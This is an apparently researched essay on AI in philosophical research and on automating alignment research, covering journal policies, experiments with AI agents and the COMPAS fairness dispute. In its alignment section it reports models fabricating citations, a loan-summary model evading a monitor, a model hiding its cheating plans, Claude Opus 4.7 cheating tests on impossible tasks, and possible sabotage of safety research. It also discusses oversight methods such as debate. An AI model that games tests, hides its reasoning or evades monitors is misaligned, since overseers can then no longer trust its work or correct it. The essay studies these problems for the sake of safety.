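The 12% covers different uses, because Noichl counted any text that seemed to have been written or reworked by a model. A Brazilian philosopher who had Claude correct her English would count just like someone who had it write the whole paper. If she got her objections from Claude but wrote every sentence herself, she probably wouldn't count at all. The program is also a poor basis for accusing anyone, because an editor who ran 1,000 honest submissions through it would wrongly suspect about ten authors.

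### Finding and mapping the literature

In February 2026, Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, published a post about PhilLit, an AI tool for reviewing philosophical literature. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* describes how Kelly Truelove then had ChatGPT read the post and predict readers' comments. ChatGPT predicted that philosophers would mostly assess PhilLit as a tool, with curiosity, cautious optimism and some scepticism. The actual comments didn't match this prediction. This was a single post, but a program that maps a debate also has to represent what philosophers think, even when their reactions aren't the obvious ones.

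The philosopher Louis Vervoort is more impressed with language models. According to Laas's Estonian radio commentary *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, Vervoort thinks they already map existing positions very well. He expects them to take over more and more of the next step, building a theory that solves several related problems at once. For example, an account of causation should fit science, everyday speech, and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely choose. Laas thinks it is an open question whether models can produce anything that doesn't follow from their training data, such as a new school of philosophy.

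Models also make mistakes on much simpler tasks. One commenter on Daily Nous asked Claude to find two lines from a famous epic poem. Claude attributed them to several wrong works, and when the commenter named the right one, Claude made up the book and line numbers. *Show Us the Prompts* (Boudry, 2026) describes a speech that the rector of Boudry's university had ChatGPT write. Three of its four quotations were made up.

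These errors are embarrassing but easy to catch, because a reader can check whether a quotation appears in the source. Literature searches are unusual in philosophy because part of the result can be marked right or wrong. Omissions are harder to notice. A philosopher who knows a debate will see that an important objection is missing, but a newcomer, who most needs the overview, probably won't. Whether a paper supports the position listed beside it is a matter of interpretation, which is why Clay and Ontiveros wanted people to check such links.

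### Objections and redrafting

Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, thinks that if a writer may ask a human to do something, then other things equal, she may ask a language model to do it (reported in Weinberg 2026, *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*). By this rule, she may ask the model for objections to her thesis or for cuts when she is over the word limit, but she may not take credit for an article the model wrote, since she couldn't do that with a human ghostwriter's article either.

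Journals have different rules on AI use. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the editors of *Ethics* regard it as plagiarism to present a model's objections as one's own, but authors may use AI content if they disclose which tools they used and how. Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* is stricter and requires authors to confirm that they haven't used generative AI for a paper's content, style or citations. So a philosopher who asks Claude for ten objections, answers the best one and says where it came from has followed van Oosterum's rule and the policy at *Ethics*, but she can't submit the paper to the Kennedy Institute's journal.

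The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that refusing such help could be a fault. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, he imagines that experts compare two versions of a paper, without knowing which was written with AI, and prefer the AI-assisted one. He likens an author who refused the help in that case to a researcher who chose the second-best statistical test. Some philosophers replied that philosophy is more like a conversation or a game, and one compared using AI to looking up the answer to today's Wordle. Bloom answers that serious scholars have to give up certain pleasures.

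His argument depends on the AI's help being good, but human raters rejected most of Claude's objections in the Counterexample Game. An author who answered every objection of that quality would write a longer and worse paper.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that using AI to redraft a paper is riskier than it looks, even though the author already has her argument. In the post that Daily Nous quotes, he says that people think much less actively when they approve a sentence than when they write one, so they let an approximate word pass. They also don't know everything that guides their own choice of words. Suppose a model changes "justified" to "reasonable" in a paper on knowledge to avoid repeating a word. If the author had been using the two words for different things, she could approve the change and end up with an argument that no longer works. A careful author can guard against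 this in key definitions, but checking every sentence this way would be slow.

Clay and Ontiveros set aside artificial philosophers in 2023, but they are now building a system much closer to one. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, which looks up sources, develops arguments, examines objections and assembles an overall answer to a philosophical question. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. People can challenge both the premises and that claim, and later inquiries can build on the record. Clay and Ontiveros report a working prototype, which for now handles philosophical questions about AI research.

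The prototype uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, on arguments written in formal terms. Lean could confirm that the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is valid, but it can't settle the dispute over that argument, which was about whether a premise already contained a moral claim. Someone still has to judge what the premises mean and whether to accept them.

### An article that Claude mostly wrote

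In August 2026, readers of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a journal of moral and political philosophy, learned that Claude had written most of one of its articles. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, explains how he made the article and compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

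The editors knew this when they published the article. They listed Goldstein as its author and described Claude's part in the acknowledgements, which the journal prints at the end, so a reader could finish the article before finding out. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) quotes the journal's editor as saying it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure.

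Van Oosterum's rule is hard to follow here. A human student who had written most of an article would expect to be named as an author, not just thanked. But the editors of *Ethics* don't accept AI authors, because a model can't take responsibility for a paper. If other editors agree, an article like Goldstein's can't name Claude as an author, even though Claude wrote most of it. Claude has no career that this could harm, but the omission might mislead a hiring committee about what Goldstein can write without AI.

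The case is good evidence that a model can draft most of a publishable article when an expert directs it, but much weaker evidence that a model could have done so alone, since Goldstein chose what to argue and removed errors Claude had left in. The editors' decision is also weaker evidence of the article's quality than an ordinary acceptance would be. Both Goldstein and the editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, described publication as an experiment, so the editors had a reason to publish besides the strength of the argument.

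Most submissions of this kind seem to be much worse. In *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* on Daily Nous, the philosopher and editor Kenny Easwaran says he has suspected about a dozen papers of being substantially AI-written. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, though he recognised another as AI-written only after a referee had reported on it. Some set up a formalism they never used, or promised an argument they never gave. About half argued that AI can't be a knower or give testimony.

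Daniel Greco, another philosopher who edits and referees, has had a similar experience with long papers that have very little substance. But people notice AI most easily when it writes badly. Easwaran and Greco might not have suspected a philosopher who used AI as carefully as Goldstein did and didn't disclose it, so their experience probably understates what experts can do with AI.

### Whether journals should publish AI papers

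Eleven days after Goldstein's post, Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the journal would prohibit AI-authored content from then on. Seth Lazar, one of the journal's associate editors, said that journals identify talented researchers as well as spread new knowledge. He argued that there are few other ways to identify talent, while there are many other ways to spread knowledge.

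Goldstein's stated aim was to discover "new, important truths", and Lazar's argument doesn't deny that AI can help with that. It would apply even if AI papers were excellent, because they would still reveal little about the people who submitted them. Lazar also doubts that philosophical progress consists only of accumulating true claims. *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a conference and annual volume that Lazar has launched for this reason. Lazar thinks meeting in person matters more now that a model can produce a superficially plausible paper in one attempt.

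The case for the ban is weakest in assuming that good AI papers would find readers elsewhere. Philosophers can't read everything, and Schwitzgebel argues that the role of journals is increasingly to pick out what deserves their attention. An important argument on an obscure website might reach almost nobody. Greco therefore thinks journals should publish any paper that makes a worthwhile contribution, whether a person or an AI wrote it, though he hasn't yet seen a good one that he thought was AI-written.

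Schwitzgebel himself draws the opposite conclusion. If a respected colleague has worked hard to find the right words, her effort is evidence that a paper is worth reading. If she has only approved a model's text, readers lose much of that evidence, even if the words are the same. One commenter noticed this when reading drafts that Claude had produced from the commenter's own half-written papers. The commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense in the end, but lacked that confidence with Claude and so had less reason to keep trying. Boudry likewise argues that AI prose exploits the charity readers extend to writers.

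Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter disagreed, because papers vary a great deal even in top journals and the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. Both points seem right, but for different authors. If I respect a philosopher's earlier work, knowing that she wrote the paper gives me evidence of its quality beyond the journal's approval. I learn much less from knowing that the author is human if I've never heard of her.

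The journal's approval is weaker evidence of a paper's quality if referees rely on AI too. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a PhD student who received a long, detailed and generally positive report and later suspected that a model had written it. It also cites a 2024 estimate that models wrote 7–17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science papers. A model that overrates fluent arguments would be a particularly bad referee for papers written with AI.

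Some philosophers propose a compromise in which journals accept AI papers only if a human author sponsors them. Editors could then hold someone accountable and wouldn't face an endless queue of submissions. Journals could still publish human-only volumes, and some could remain closed to AI altogether. Schwitzgebel could object that a sponsor might approve a paper without reading it carefully. One remedy would be to let each person sponsor only one paper a year. A philosopher who had to choose among fifty drafts would have a reason to read them closely, and readers could take her choice as some evidence of the paper's quality.

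A sponsor could also answer the complaint that nobody takes responsibility for AI text. *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* makes this complaint. Gunkel attached a note on how he had produced the paper with ChatGPT, and according to the post, he gives up responsibility for the text in that note. Van Oosterum would say that an author remains responsible for whatever appears under his name, just as he is for an assistant's mistakes. That settles who is to blame, but readers may also want someone who can defend the reasoning. They could test whether the sponsor can do so by asking her why a certain premise is there. If she has to ask Claude, she is accountable for an argument she doesn't understand.

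All these rules rely on authors to be honest about their use of AI, but in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025), Michele Loi argues that academic publishing penalises those who disclose substantial help, and proposes a separate venue for such work. A commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers (about 0.1%) disclosed AI assistance, far below any plausible rate of use. Bans make the problem worse by giving authors who would otherwise disclose their use a reason to hide it. Eli Alshanetsky points out that without a way to verify who wrote a text, editors must rely on pledges and their own suspicions, which favour authors they already trust.

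A disagreement about what philosophers would lose underlies these practical questions. Greco compares them to doctors who find meaning in looking for a cure for cancer, and says it would be perverse for the doctors to block someone else's cure so they could keep looking. Daniel Groll replies that a patient can benefit from a cure without understanding it, whereas better philosophy is no use to people who can't appreciate it, and they learn to appreciate it largely by doing it. Greco accepts much of this, but says he enjoyed working through proofs in logic without expecting to discover a theorem like Gödel's. He thinks people might study an AI's arguments in the same spirit, though he admits they might not be motivated to.

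Philosophers may not agree soon on a common policy for using AI in research. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) announces a conference at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027, where the editors of many leading journals and presses will discuss such a policy. Easwaran doubts that a profession this large and varied can or should coordinate, and would rather see different groups try different rules.

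### How much faster the work could go

Suppose a philosopher spends 100 hours on a paper: 60 on work she could hand to AI, such as searching, summarising and drafting, and 40 on work she keeps. If AI makes its share ten times faster, those 60 hours shrink to 6. The paper then takes 46 hours, so she works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so she could work at most 2.5 times as fast.

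In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It implies that faster AI soon adds little unless people also hand over more of the work. If AI did its sixty hours of work a hundred times faster instead of ten, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.2 to about 2.5. If she kept just ten hours for herself, AI that was ten times faster would make her more than five times as fast. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects a change of this sort. He thinks AI systems will drive a significant portion of philosophical research, and that philosophy will come to depend much more on capital.

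People should probably keep choosing the thesis themselves. Goldstein kept that step, and when Dickens asked Claude for new proofs, it was poor at finding anything worth proving. People should also make most of the decisions about which objections succeed, because models still rank objections less reliably than experts do. AI can speed up this step, but not tenfold. For example, screening counterexamples with Opus would cut a philosopher's reading by 40%, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. A machine with access to the sources could check that quotations exist.

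Having AI write a draft also creates work, because the philosopher has to check it. If checking takes 15 hours, her paper takes 61 hours and the speed-up falls to about 1.6. If she writes partly for her own understanding, she can't hand over the steps that give her that understanding, however well a model does them.

The calculation leaves out referees and readers. If authors produce twice as many papers and referees have no more time than before, each paper gets less scrutiny or waits longer. Editors already complain about large numbers of AI submissions. Writing papers faster would then make the profession slower at sorting good arguments from bad ones, and conceptual progress depends on that sorting at least as much as on the number of papers.

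### The AI Philosophy Competition

The AI Philosophy Competition may soon show whether AI can produce better essays. Easwaran and Greco are on its committee, along with David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves, Herman Cappelen and other philosophers. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised it with funding from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give some guidance, and entrants had to report how they had produced it. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

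A winning essay that impressed this committee would be better evidence than the Goldstein case, because the judges don't have a journal to fill and will compare many essays. It would still be weak evidence of what a model usually produces. If only 2% of a model's essays are excellent, an entrant who generates a hundred has about an 87% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98^100), but he also has to recognise it. If he is a good philosopher, he deserves part of the credit for the winning essay.

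The reports on method could help to separate the entrant's contribution from the AI's. An entrant who read a hundred drafts and chose one did much of the judging himself. If he instead let another model choose, and the committee agreed with its choice, the result would support the claim that AI can work alone. The judges also know that every essay comes mostly from AI, which could make them stricter or more lenient. Mixing in essays by philosophers, without telling the judges which were which, would show how the best AI essays compare.

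The entrants' methods may matter more than the winning essays. One commenter on the announcement hopes the best entrants will find general ways to make AI better at philosophy, but he predicts they will find only patches for faults that AI companies will fix anyway.

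## Alignment research by AI and its conceptual part

Much alignment research consists of experiments on models, but some of its questions are as conceptual as the question of what knowledge is. A wrong answer to one of these could lead a company to release a dangerous system, whereas a bad philosophy essay harms hardly anyone. So people can let an AI write a hundred philosophy essays and see what comes out, but they have to be more careful when they use it for alignment research.

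### What counts as deception

Developers would like a detector that warns them when a model is deceiving them. To test one, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples, partly because it is unclear what should count as deception.

Smith and colleagues want a detector for strategic deception, which they explain by contrast with examples from animals. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect can't help it. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, so it whines when it only wants to play, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is strategic because she bets as she does in order to make her opponent believe something.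 If she thought he wouldn't fall for it, she would play differently.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is more like the dog or the poker player. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have planned this to hide what it was doing, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, but they think only further experiments could show this. One can test the dog by seeing whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, researchers can change what the prompt implies about other people's beliefs and see whether the model behaves differently.

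Such experiments help only if people agree that deception depends on what the deceiver is trying to make others believe, and not everyone does. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behaviour that causes false beliefs and benefits the system as deception, so on that definition the loan model deceived the monitor whatever it intended. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the usual view in philosophy, that deception requires an intention to cause the false belief. This excludes honest mistakes. It also excludes role play, which is awkward because researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a part in a fictional scenario.

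*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately keep accurate beliefs. But Smith and colleagues found that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere.

This is conceptual analysis, with definitions and awkward cases, but unlike the search for a definition of knowledge, it has a practical purpose. Smith and colleagues chose the narrow definition because developers can already measure and reduce simpler faults such as flattery, whereas a strategic deceiver might defeat the developers' tests. People can judge a definition by whether it identifies the behaviour they most need to catch, even if they never agree on what "deception" really means.

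### When evidence is enough

Developers in some dangerous industries have to make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

A safety case for an advanced AI system would have to rely on indirect evidence, because nobody can safely put the system where it could do serious harm and see what happens. A system that answers honestly in ten thousand tests might still be dishonest when it runs a company's accounts and nobody is watching. Ten thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. Someone has to argue that the tests are enough like the real situation, and someone else has to judge that argument.

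Even seeing the results might not settle whether a system was aligned. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He imagines an AI inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its developers would have been delighted, but if transformers later did terrible damage, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann thinks people should instead fix the standard in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. People would then have to decide what the standard is, since "what the user intended" could mean her literal instruction, her broader goal or an outcome she would have approved of.

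### The argument from urgency

Given how much could go wrong, why let AI do any of this work? Carlsmith's main reason is time. His argument, in outline, is as follows:

1. AI may greatly speed up capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and the more powerful systems would then speed it up further.
2. Making those systems safe may take a great deal of work.
3. If people have to do that work themselves, they will be too few and too slow to keep up.
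4. So either AI must speed up safety research as well, or developers must slow down.

Suppose that building the next generation of AI and learning to make it safe would each take people two years. If AI makes capability research ten times faster, the new system is ready in about ten weeks, when people have done only a tenth of the safety work. If AI also does 80% of the safety work ten times faster, but people still do the conceptual 20% at their old speed, the safety work takes about 29 weeks by Amdahl's law. The conceptual part takes 21 of those weeks, and the safety work finishes about 19 weeks after the new system is ready.

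The argument fails if safety needs little work, or if governments and companies slow capability research enough. Carlsmith supports slowing down but doubts that the world will manage a long pause. Capability research might also speed up less than the example assumes, since AI systems can cheat or flatter their evaluators there too. But capability researchers can more often measure progress with a number, so AI is likely to help them sooner.

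### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith wants developers to aim first for AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI could be much less capable than a superintelligence, and so easier to make safe. To get there, he would have developers first automate the alignment research that experiments can check. They would then use a huge amount of this automated research to improve how people evaluate conceptual research, so that they could safely automate that as well.

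The first step covers questions such as whether punishing a model for writing down its plans to cheat stops the cheating. In one experiment, the model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. Researchers can run such experiments as fast as their computers allow and can examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour, which makes the field easier to study than much of biology.

For the second step, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. A reader can judge a textbook on string theory by checking what it says or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. People usually do some of both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts Bob could invent anything so good. The same story would be weaker evidence if Bob were far cleverer.

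Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI outputs. In decomposition, people break a hard question into smaller ones that they or an AI can answer. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that this person can recognise a flaw once the opposing AI has pointed it out, even if she would never have found it herself.

Evidence that debate makes judges more accurate is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it. On related topics it rose from 51% to 58%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. When weaker language models were the judges, debate sometimes raised their accuracy and sometimes lowered it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in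 which debate did best but all four worked less well as the supervised system got stronger.

Researchers can run such tests only where they know the right answer. For philosophy, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether those people catch them with an AI's help. This would give researchers known answers for conceptual work, but only for the kinds of mistake that someone knows how to plant.

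Evaluating the process mostly means working out how an AI will behave on tasks that nobody can check. Suppose people can check physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. They could also study its internal workings for signs that it is trying to get the answer right.

Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone broke the task into pieces and AIs debated every piece. His plan requires less, because the evaluators would be experts and the AI's work would be only about as good as that of the best of them. Evaluation becomes harder if an AI might deliberately sabotage the research, because people would then need much stricter checks.

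### Ten failures with a score

An experiment from August 2026 bears on the first step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller language models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and making claims that a source doesn't support.

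Five agents at a time worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could also read each other's results.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed:

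(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would close half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. Methods also failed if they made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

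The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for wider testing worked on larger models. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models nearly always did better than the untrained ones.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

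This comparison favours the agents. They could see how an idea scored and improve it, whereas the humans submitted an idea and never learned its score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The scoring is hard on first attempts, because an idea must improve every benchmark to score above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks did so. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that agents can search for methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers received.

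In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least on failures that people know how to measure.

People had done the conceptual part of all this work before the agents started. They had decided that these ten behaviours were failures, defined them and built benchmarks for them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) argues more generally that a field's concepts determine what counts as evidence and how to measure progress.

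For deception, the agents had to reduce how often a model under pressure stated something it "privately knows to be false", without needing to ask whether this was the right thing to reduce. Chen and colleagues mention MASK as an example of a public benchmark for deception, but Smith and colleagues doubt that a model which lies in a MASK scenario is always deceiving anyone, since it may just be playing a part. If they are right, an agent could improve a model's score on such a benchmark without making the model less likely to deceive its developers strategically.

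### Open-ended questions without a score

A month earlier, Opus 4.8 had done much worse on a different kind of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data no longer resembles the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

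The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they clearly rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The reviewers mainly complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the work on tables, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, rejected them after small tests and then argued that no method of this sort would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". In the work on personas, the agent had apparently picked the personality traits by hand, and the reviewer thought that one of its measures might be circular. Both papers were also very hard to read.

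The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, including that counting words from a fixed list might measure what a text was about rather than how wordy it was. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end. The AI reviewers seem to have been better at finding the faults than the agents were at repairing them. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

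Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The same model succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt. The agents in the other experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they decided badly. But neither of the questions they worked on was conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, since experiments could help to answer both. This is a problem for his first step, because much of the research that experiments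 can check still requires someone to choose the right experiment and interpret the results. The success with benchmarks is little evidence that AI can do this.

### Honest mistakes in a safety assessment

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry more about bad research that looks good than about bad research that reviewers would reject, since rejected papers do little damage. They consider a plan like Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new system has no hidden aims of its own. They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are honest.

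Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding what a test on a weak model shows about a strong one. They think an AI's mistakes on such tasks would be harder to spot than a human researcher's, partly because of how developers train the AI. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers can recognise only 50 of them. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 45 of those and none of the others. The research now has 55 errors, but reviewers can find only five of them and may well conclude that it is nearly perfect.

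An AI's mistakes may also differ from a person's. For example, when writing a test for hidden aims, it might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who has only checked human work might not think to look at the file name.

Even if every study were sound, people could go wrong in combining them. Suppose that, before any research, a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe system would pass each of ten studies, while a dangerous one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a dangerous system would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so ten passes would reduce the chance that the system is dangerous to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would let even a dangerous system pass every one. After ten passes, the chance that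 the system is dangerous would still be about 9%, and a thousand more studies based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

Copies of one AI share their training, so their studies are especially likely to contain the same errors. The copies could also produce far more studies than people have time to compare.

Finally, an AI might defend its conclusion with an argument that people can't follow, perhaps because it uses concepts they don't have. They then couldn't find an error in it.

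In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments and a better theory eventually changed their minds. Their mistake harmed nobody. But if people wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI is safe and release it, they may not get a chance to correct the error.

Bowkis and colleagues show that this could happen, but they don't show how likely it is. They cite evidence that current models cut corners when a task is too hard. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. But they admit that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. They predict from how training works that future errors will be harder to catch. I find this plausible, since training on feedback can't remove mistakes that nobody notices,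 but the prediction itself rests on a conceptual argument that nobody has yet tested on research of this kind.

They consider two main remedies. One is to train an AI on a related task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI will have learned to predict the wrong thing.

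The other remedy is scalable oversight. People could break a safety assessment into smaller questions, but some of these would still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment is to the new system. They would also have to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that deals properly with answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

They propose experiments on both remedies. In one, non-experts would use AI to judge work that experts can check. In another, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, also with AI help, would try to find them. They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read closely. Another AI would then test the quality of the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. A mistake that ran through all the original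 papers could survive this test, because studies that repeated it would predict the original conclusions very well.

### Can people hand over all of it?

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) raises a more basic objection. He favors getting some help from AI, but says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Someone has to make sure that the AI doing the research is itself aligned. If people then step back, building that AI was their last piece of alignment research, and everything afterwards depends on how well they did it. Conitzer doubts that they could do it well while knowing so little about what they are preparing for.

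Carlsmith answers a similar charge of circularity by arguing that people might build an AI that can do conceptual research without first doing much of it themselves, just as they might build an AI physicist without doing much physics. The comparison shows that the plan isn't contradictory, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to trust the AI's work. People could test an AI physicist's theories by experiment, even if they could never have thought of them, but they have no such test for an AI's argument that a certain kind of evidence is enough to call a system safe. Carlsmith accepts that the case for trusting the first AI researchers would be partly conceptual, though he is cautiously optimistic that people could make that case without major new ideas.

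Conitzer and Carlsmith disagree less than it may seem. Conitzer's objection is strongest against handing the work over to AI completely, and Carlsmith's plan would let people keep supervising it.

But Conitzer doubts that their supervision would mean much for long. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever go against a computer program that labels a defendant "high-risk". It would be harder still for people to overrule an AI far more intelligent than they are when it argued that an even more intelligent one was safe. This worry seems right about a late stage, when people can no longer follow the arguments, but it is weaker at the start, when experts can still read an AI's work, hide errors in it to test the reviewers and refuse to go on if the results are poor.

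At that stage, people have a particular reason to keep deciding for themselves what counts as a failure. Conitzer notes that leading models have gone wrong in several new ways in the last two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly foresaw them. Chen and colleagues' agents could not have worked on unforeseen failures, because nobody would have written a benchmark for them.

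## Fairness and the choice between conflicting definitions

In the alignment experiments, people had defined the failures before the AI agents began, but people disagree about how to define fairness. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Within about a year, the dispute led to clear conceptual progress and raised a question that people still haven't settled.

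### A score that passed one test and failed another

COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed, scores defendants from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, judges used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 investigation by journalists, compares scores from 2013 and 2014 with the defendants' later criminal records. The journalists treated any score above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and other minor matters. They found the following:

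| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

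Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same thing regardless of race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges, who were the customers, but that defendants saw it very differently, particularly those COMPAS had misclassified.

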